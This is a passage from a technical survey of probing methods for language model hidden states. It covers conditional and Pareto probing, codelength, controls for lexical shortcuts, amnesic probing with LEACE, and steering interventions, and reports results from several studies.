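With the hidden state alone, layer 4 was best and the last layer was 0.044 bits worse. With the word vector added, layer 8 was best, but layers 4 to 11 were nearly equal and the last layer was only 0.008 bits worse than layer 8. Most of the apparent decline in later layers was therefore a loss of information about the word itself. Adding the word vector also narrowed the differences between layers for grammatical relations, but did not change the pattern for names or sentiment.

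With linear probes, the baseline includes only what a linear classifier can extract from the word vector. If a layer makes some other property of the word linearly extractable, conditional probing measures this as new information, even though it comes from the word itself and not from context.

### Accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue that neither accuracy nor simplicity is a sensible goal by itself. They measure a linear probe's complexity by the nuclear norm of its weight matrix, the sum of its singular values. This norm roughly reflects how many directions the probe uses and how strongly it uses them. For neural network probes, they measure complexity by the accuracy that the same architecture can reach on training data with shuffled labels.

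A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. For example, a probe with a complexity of 2 and an accuracy of 90 per cent and another with a complexity of 5 and an accuracy of 97 per cent can both be optimal. A third with a complexity of 8 and an accuracy of 96 per cent can't be, because the second is simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form a curve, and researchers can compare hidden states by the area under it, which the paper calls the hypervolume.

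When only simplicity mattered, one-hot vectors, which give each word its own arbitrary code, did best on part-of-speech tagging. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and one-hot vectors gave higher accuracy than BERT at every level of complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm. This is because a word's identity is the most useful clue to its part of speech, and a probe can trivially read that identity from a one-hot vector. Looking up each word's label in the training data gave 86 per cent accuracy in English.

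Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend harder tasks. When a probe had to reconstruct the grammatical structure of whole English sentences, a difference appeared that tagging had hidden. The hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT also led in three of the other four languages, but not in Marathi.

They also point out that a variational codelength depends on the distribution $\alpha$, so a researcher's choice of $\alpha$ can favour some probes over others. The online code needs no such distribution, but it depends on the training procedure and the order of the examples.

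### Ceilings and shortcuts

Mutual information and usable information also have a ceiling, because hidden states can't provide more than $H(T)$ bits about the label. Once a probe predicts nearly every label with high confidence, estimates for different layers are almost the same. Conditional probing has an even lower ceiling, since the hidden state can add only information that the baseline lacks. The online code can separate layers after their accuracies have converged because its length also depends on how many examples the probe needs to learn the task. A Pareto curve can also separate them if simpler probes score below the ceiling.

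None of these measures distinguishes a concept from a shortcut by itself, and codelength can even make the problem worse. If every positive prompt ends in a question mark, a probe may need only a few examples to learn this, so a layer that makes the question mark easy to read would have a shorter codelength than a layer that makes the concept readable but requires more examples. In the example with 800 labels, layer A could be the one with the shortcut. Preferring simple probes has the same problem, as the success of one-hot vectors in the Pareto experiments shows.

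Conditional probing can discount a shortcut that the researcher has identified. Adding the final punctuation mark to the baseline gives it to both probes, so the comparison measures only how much the hidden state helps predict the label among prompts with the same ending. Shortcuts missing from the baseline still count as added information. If the punctuation predicts the label perfectly, the hidden state adds nothing, whatever it contains. The same would happen with Sahoo and colleagues' data if the benchmark were the baseline.

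### Recent applications

Researchers still use codelength to study language models. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) applies it to gender information, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) applies it to scores from methods that explain how models use their context. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines it with a control task for Chronos, a time series model. A good probe should shorten the code for the real labels but not for the control labels.

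Papers often report a compression score instead of a number of bits, but they don't all define it the same way. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) divides the number of bits needed to send the labels without a probe by the codelength, so a higher score is better. The paper on gender uses the inverse ratio, so a lower score is better. Layer A in the example would score 4.0 by the first definition and 0.25 by the second.

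Many datasets for probing large language models are much smaller than those Voita and Titov used. Their first block was 0.1 per cent of 950,028 labels, or about 950, whereas the same share of Aiersilan's 280 training statements would be less than one. With so little data, the first block must be a larger share of the total, and the order of the examples can change the codelength considerably. Averaging over several random orders would reduce this variation.

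Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, extends the idea behind conditional probing by adding a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. Garg scores a probe by the share of the gap between the baseline and this ceiling that it covers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

Garg first tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies, a task for which the ceiling can be calculated. Under a distribution shift, the $R^2$ that the hidden states added to the baseline fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the gap between the baseline and the ceiling also shrank, from 0.62 to 0.33. The hidden states still provided about 95 per cent of the available improvement, so the added $R^2$ fell because the new data were less informative, not because the representation had got worse.

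Garg then compared published probes of large language models with text-only baselines, using a perfect score as the ceiling because the true one is unknown. Llama-2 probes for the coordinates of places around the world covered 63 to 77 per cent of the gap between baseline and ceiling. For places in New York City, the baseline had an $R^2$ of 0.33, while the probes scored 0.22 on the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.36 on the 70-billion-parameter one. The New York results are therefore not good evidence that the models encode a map of the city beyond clues in the place names, such as boroughs and street numbers.

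A classifier that used only word and character sequences reached 97 to 99 per cent accuracy on statements about which of two numbers is larger. When Garg trained it on those statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy was 49 per cent, while the published truth probes reached 97 per cent.

Probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status scored 94 to 98 per cent, but the text baseline scored 92 to 98 per cent. The role-played conversations openly revealed these attributes. Because the probes had so little room to improve on the baseline, Garg concludes that their scores can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents the attributes internally.

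## Tests with changed inputs and with interventions on the network

Researchers can test whether a probe depends on a suspected cue by building test data in which that cue no longer predicts the label. To test whether the network uses the information the probe decodes, they can alter the hidden states and see whether the network's output changes.

### Splits with no shared words

In a word-disjoint split, the words that determine the label in the test set never occur in the training set. A probe therefore can't succeed by memorising those words, but it can still use similarities between words.

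In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with 26 layers, to separate positive from negative adjectives in fixed sentence templates. None of the adjectives in the 48 test prompts appeared in the 144 training prompts, but the probe still scored 1.000 on the token embeddings, before the first layer. According to Leung, this is because the embedding of "glorious" lies close to that of "wonderful", so a boundary learned from one word also works for the other. A shuffled-label control did not reveal this reliance on similar embeddings.

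### Why matched pairs still contain a lexical cue

A matched pair is two texts that are as similar as possible but have different labels. If all the data come in such pairs, topic, length and template can't predict the label. But if the two texts differ in only one word, the difference in label must depend on that word. In "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", a word-count classifier gives "she", "the" and "woman" the same weight in both sentences, so the scores differ only because of "betrayed" and "greeted". The classifier will label new pairs correctly if they contain words it has already seen with the same label.

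Reblitz-Richardson measured how accurately word counts alone predict the labels in four sets of matched pairs. The table compares these accuracies with the average accuracy of linear probes across the layers of OLMo-2 1B at training step 36,000.

| What differs within a pair | Word counts | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| One morally loaded word | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| One positive or negative adjective | 0.80 | 0.98 |
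| One or two mild words that change the moral meaning | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Grammatical correctness | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The probes did best on the two sets where word counts also did well. They reached an average accuracy of 0.70 sooner on those sets, at step 1,000 for morally loaded words and step 5,000 for the mild ones. Reblitz-Richardson therefore takes the early success as evidence that loaded words had become easy to separate, not that the model had learned to judge actions.

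Both halves of a pair should be on the same side of the split. Otherwise, as with the statements in CounterFact, a classifier may memorise the label of one half and wrongly give it to the other, which makes the lexical cue look weaker than it is.

Pairs that contain the same words in different roles remove the word-count cue. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) used pairs of questions that reverse cause and effect, such as "Does smoking cause cancer?" and "Does cancer cause smoking?" A word-count classifier receives identical input for both questions, so it gives the same answer to both and gets exactly one right. Word order can still provide a cue. If "smoking" is the cause in many pairs, a classifier only needs to detect whether "smoking" comes before the other term.

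### Labels that depend on a combination of cues

In Leung's second experiment, the label was positive for "wonderful" and "not terrible", and negative for "terrible" and "not wonderful". Each adjective occurred equally often with either label, as did "not", so no single word predicted the label.

No weighted sum of word counts can classify all four phrases correctly. Let "wonderful" contribute $p$ to the score, "terrible" $q$, "not" $m$, and the rest of the sentence $c$. The classifier calls a phrase positive if its score is above zero, so it would need

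$$p+c>0, \qquad q+m+c>0, \qquad q+c<0, \qquad p+m+c<0$$

Adding the first two conditions gives $p+q+m+2c>0$, while adding the last two gives $p+q+m+2c<0$, so the conditions can't all hold. The argument also applies to linear probes on averaged token embeddings, which are word-count classifiers too.

Three of the four conditions can hold together, so a weighted sum could still reach 75 per cent if the four kinds of phrase are equally common. But logistic regression on perfectly balanced data has its lowest loss when all the word weights are zero, which leaves it at chance. In Leung's experiment, word counts did score at chance. The probes had 192 training prompts and 64 test prompts, with these results:

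| Layer | 0 (embeddings) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.000 |

With 64 prompts, a score at chance has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so layers 1 to 3 are hard to distinguish from chance. Accuracy at layer 4 is 73 per cent, below the 75 per cent that a probe could reach by using the adjective and the negation as separate cues. Accuracy exceeds that limit from layer 5 onwards, which is good evidence that the network has combined the adjective with the negation by then.

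In the upper layers, the probes for plain and negated adjectives both score about 1.000, but only the result for negated adjectives depends on the network's processing. Leung warns against concluding that the network computes negation at layer 8. The probe shows where the combined label becomes linearly readable, and other parts of the network may have computed it earlier in a different form. Accuracy also stays at 1.000 after layer 8, so the experiment can't distinguish the later layers.

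### A moral test set that the probe passes

Reblitz-Richardson built the set with mild words to test whether a probe can detect moral meaning that depends on context. It contains 200 pairs in four constructions:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Motive | She lied to her parents to protect / humiliate her younger brother |
| Target | He gave the last loaf of bread to the hungry / wealthy stranger |
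| Consequence | He kept the secret to keep his sister safe / hurt |
| Role | The judge accepted the gift to free the innocent / guilty prisoner |

The main verb stays the same within each pair, and no sentence contains any of 47 strongly loaded words such as "murder". But many pairs still differ in only one word, which can serve as a lexical cue. Reblitz-Richardson therefore trained each probe on three constructions and tested it on the fourth, whose contrasting words hardly occur in the other three.

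In the transfer test on the fully trained OLMo-2 1B, the probes averaged 0.848 accuracy, ranging from 0.80 to 0.91 across the four constructions. This was close to their 0.858 on new pairs of familiar constructions. A word-count classifier scored 0.598 on the transfer test, so the test would have exposed reliance on particular words, and the probes passed it. They did not pass it early in training. Their transfer accuracy was 0.55 in the untrained network and levelled off at about 0.82 around step 9,000.

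The word-count classifier is a weak baseline here because it treats "protect" and "safe" as unrelated. Token embeddings would be a stronger baseline, since they already place related words close together, as Leung's first experiment showed. A probe could therefore transfer by detecting pleasant words. The target construction is some evidence against this, because its morally better sentence contains "hungry" and its worse one contains "wealthy".

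Reblitz-Richardson considers the role construction decisive. Word counts did worst on it, at 0.57, while the probes transferred to it with an accuracy of 0.81. But the published examples still swap one word for another, such as "innocent" for "guilty". Pairs with exactly the same words in different roles would be a stronger test.

### Nonsense words and distracting nouns

Probes for grammar can exploit word meanings. In a sentence with "dog", "chased" and "ball", the meanings alone suggest which noun is the subject. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested probes on what they call Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. They made these by replacing many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in ordinary sentences with invented words that had regular English endings, while keeping the grammatical structure the same.

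One study trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences to predict which words are grammatically linked, using hidden states from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and then tested them on nonsense sentences. One kind learned to predict how many grammatical links separate two words, and the other learned to find the links directly. The share of correct links that the second kind found was on average 15.4 percentage points lower on the nonsense sentences than on ordinary ones. It still beat every baseline, and for BERT it beat word vectors combined with word positions by 20.4 points.

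The first kind did worse relative to its baselines. Its score is the correlation between predicted and actual distances. One baseline ignores the words and predicts the most common structure for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, or by 53 per cent, and RoBERTa's fell by 77 per cent. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 of a baseline that links each word to the next.

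Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes partly relied on meaning, but they make no claim about whether the networks encode grammar. A probe trained on ordinary sentences may have learned to use meaning even though grammatical information was available. They recommend also training probes on nonsense sentences, but they had too few invented words to do this themselves. Invented words are also unusual input for the networks, and the tokenizers probably split many of them into odd pieces, so the hidden states themselves may have got worse.

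In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found a different weakness in similar probes, which they trained on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large and tested on 80,000 generated sentences with controlled structures. On ordinary text, the probes were far better than a baseline that links words by how close together they are. But on sentences such as "The mouse by the cat moves", the probes for the two larger models usually got the structure wrong. They tended to link "moves" to the adjacent noun, "cat", as well as to its subject, "mouse".

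Distance alone also caused errors. When adverbs separated the subject from its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words reduced accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is probably because most grammatical links in the training data connect neighbouring words. Closeness is therefore a useful shortcut on ordinary text, and average accuracy over ordinary sentences hides the errors it causes.

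But the distracting noun's position was not the only factor, because probes also made more mistakes when the noun agreed in number with the subject. This is consistent with a probe that also responds to whether a noun and a verb could go together. Diego-Simón and colleagues note that some of the errors may come from the language models, and that a linear probe may miss grammatical information that the models encode nonlinearly.

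### Properties that the task does not need

Even when a probe detects the intended property, the network may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which a chosen property was useless, then tested whether probes could still find it. The task, using MNLI, was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one network only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense never varied and couldn't help with the task. They compared this network with one trained on an equally large sample of all tenses, and did the same for whether the subject or the object was singular.

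The table shows the probes' accuracy in per cent for a network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its hidden states. The probes had one hidden layer of 200 units, and chance was 50 per cent. The training and test data shared none of the words that determined the label.

| Initial word vectors | Training sentences | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
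| Pretrained | Property varies | 82.9 | 79.5 | 76.1 |
| Pretrained | Property constant | 82.8 | 78.8 | 75.5 |
| Random | Property varies | 63.8 | 68.5 | 63.9 |
| Random | Property constant | 63.1 | 69.1 | 63.8 |

Making a property useless for the task hardly changed how well probes could detect it. Replacing the pretrained word vectors with random ones had a much larger effect, so most of the information came from the word vectors rather than the task. The control was imperfect. The automatic rules for tense and number agreed with the probing dataset's labels only 88 to 89 per cent of the time, so some training sentences probably had the excluded value.

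Ravichander and colleagues avoided that problem with an artificial task, in which the network had to decide whether two strings of letters both began with the same letter, "a" or "b". They inserted a "c" at a random later position in half the strings, independently of the correct answer. Probes still detected the "c" well above chance. Probe accuracy was lower on networks with fewer hidden units, which suggests that a network with spare capacity keeps information the task doesn't require.

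### Removing a property from the hidden states

Amnesic probing tests whether a network uses a property by deleting that property from the hidden states. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied it to BERT-base in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed each property by iterative null-space projection, which repeatedly trains a probe and deletes its directions, until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered hidden states. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

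The table shows the results for BERT's last layer as percentages. The original word-prediction accuracy was high, about 94 per cent, because the input still contained the word to be predicted.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
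| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could detect all six properties, but removing information about where a phrase starts or ends did not reduce BERT's accuracy, so for those two properties, decodability was not evidence of use at this layer. Removing any of the other four reduced accuracy more than removing random directions did. The experiment therefore supports the claim that decodable properties may go unused, but not the claim that they usually do.

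In a second version, a mask token hid the word from BERT, as it does during BERT's training. Accuracy before any removal was about 57 per cent. Removing the phrase properties lowered it by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 points for random directions, so BERT may use the phrase properties slightly when the word is masked.

Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a probe could detect a property and how much removing that property hurt word prediction. Six properties are too few to establish much, and the number of directions removed differed greatly between them. Ranking the properties by damage gives exactly the same order as ranking them by number of directions removed. Removing grammatical relations took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT-base's hidden states, which explains why removing as many random directions was almost as harmful.

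### Damage to other information

The main objection to amnesic probing is that removing a property can also remove features correlated with it, and experiments by Kumar and colleagues support this objection. Elazar and colleagues tried to test for the problem by giving BERT the removed labels back and retraining its output layer. Word-prediction accuracy recovered to at least 92.7 per cent for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 73.8 per cent. They concluded that removing the grammatical features had also removed unrelated ones.

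Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties and compared the original removal method with two more precise ones. For each class, mean projection removes the direction given by the difference between that class's average hidden state and the average of all the others. LEACE also works in a single step, and is proven to prevent any linear classifier from recovering the property from the data LEACE was fitted on. The table shows word-prediction accuracy in per cent, with the accuracy after removing an equal number of random directions given after the slash.

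| Property removed | Original method / random | Mean projection / random | LEACE / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases, so those two results provide no evidence that BERT uses the property. With the newer methods, removing the property always did more damage than removing random directions. Removing grammatical relations caused a drop of 85 points with the original method but only 7 with LEACE, so most of the original drop came from damage other than the loss of grammatical relations.

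Comparison with random directions doesn't fully address the objection about correlated features. Suppose the network uses feature $u$, which agrees with property $z$ in 95 per cent of cases, and the hidden state doesn't encode $z$ separately. A probe for $z$ would score 95 per cent by detecting $u$. Removing the probe's direction would damage $u$ and harm the network's output, whereas removing a few random directions would barely affect $u$. Restoring the labels for $z$ would repair most of the harm because they nearly match $u$. The result would then pass both controls even though the network doesn't use $z$ itself. A better control would remove another property that correlates with $u$ about as strongly as $z$ does.

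### Why removing one direction is too little

Many studies remove only the one direction that a probe found. *Refit the Probe* shows that this usually leaves the property in place. The paper gives the example of a hidden state that records a label twice, as $h = (y, y)$. If the probe uses the first number, removing it makes that probe useless, but a new probe can read the label from the second. The effect on the network's behaviour depends on which copy the network uses, so neither a large drop in its performance nor the absence of one shows whether it needs the property.

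The paper describes small networks trained on formal tasks, including counting the open brackets at each point in a sequence. After one direction was removed, a refitted probe was within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. In one network trained on brackets, the removal lowered task accuracy by close to a third, although a refitted probe still scored 1.000.

*Refit the Probe* then removed directions until no linear probe could beat chance. In two pretrained language models, this eliminated 71 and 89 per cent of task accuracy, while removing equally many random directions eliminated under 3 per cent. This dependence is unsurprising, because the models had been fine-tuned to output the same label that the probes predicted. The result is more useful as a check on the method, because removing single directions had made some of the same representations look unnecessary.

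*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) removed the direction that a probe had found for the preferences of a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, and 98 to 99 per cent of the model's choices stayed the same. Removing single random directions left only 75 to 97 per cent unchanged. The paper suggests that the model's choices depend on many other directions, and that removing the random ones disturbed some of these. Adding the preference direction did influence choices, so a direction can be enough to change an output without being necessary for it.

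The comparison with random directions may also depend on how much variation is removed with each direction, because hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. *Refit the Probe* controlled for this by choosing random directions along which the hidden states varied about as much as along the probe's direction. Removing these random directions reduced accuracy on the task by at most 0.4 per cent.

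### Adding a direction

Steering adds a direction to the hidden states while a model produces its answer. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) used steering to test a direction that separates English from Chinese text in the model Qwen 3.5-2B. Adding the direction at layer 18 during English output made 99.4 per cent of the characters Chinese, compared with 2.7 per cent for a random direction of the same length. Steering the other way reduced Chinese characters to 0.1 per cent, compared with 86.6 per cent for a random direction.

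This is much clearer evidence than that from the steering experiment on types of reasoning, though language is an easier case because it is visible in the output. Removing the direction had a more limited effect. At the early and middle layers, the output stayed close to its original 89 per cent Chinese characters, but at layer 24, the last, the share fell to 17.6 per cent.

Tiwari and colleagues separated the features a truth probe detects from those a model's answers depend on. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Removing features that ranked high for both the probe and the model's answers changed far more true-or-false answers than removing features that ranked high only for the probe. The probe's readings, however, shifted more when the probe-only features were removed (0.24) than when the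 shared ones were (0.05). If the researchers had checked their intervention only with the probe, they would have identified the wrong features as important to the model's answers.

Other work has found that probes can identify features a network uses. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to predict from a language model's hidden states whether a subject was singular or plural. They then adjusted the hidden states to improve the probe's prediction. This had little effect on the model's predictions in general but improved them on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement.

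None of these interventions shows that the direction represents the intended concept, because the network can use a shortcut too. If a model refused requests mainly because they contained alarming words, adding a direction that represents those words would increase refusals, and removing it would reduce them. To tell whether the direction represents harmfulness or alarming words, researchers would have to repeat the intervention on harmless requests with alarming words and harmful requests without them.

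Interventions also show that the layer with the best probe accuracy is not a reliable guide to where a network uses a property. In the masked version of amnesic probing, removing part-of-speech information did some of its greatest damage around layer 3, although probes could read that information accurately only towards the last layers. In every pretrained model that *Refit the Probe* tested, probe accuracy peaked several layers after the layer where removing the probe's single direction did the most damage.
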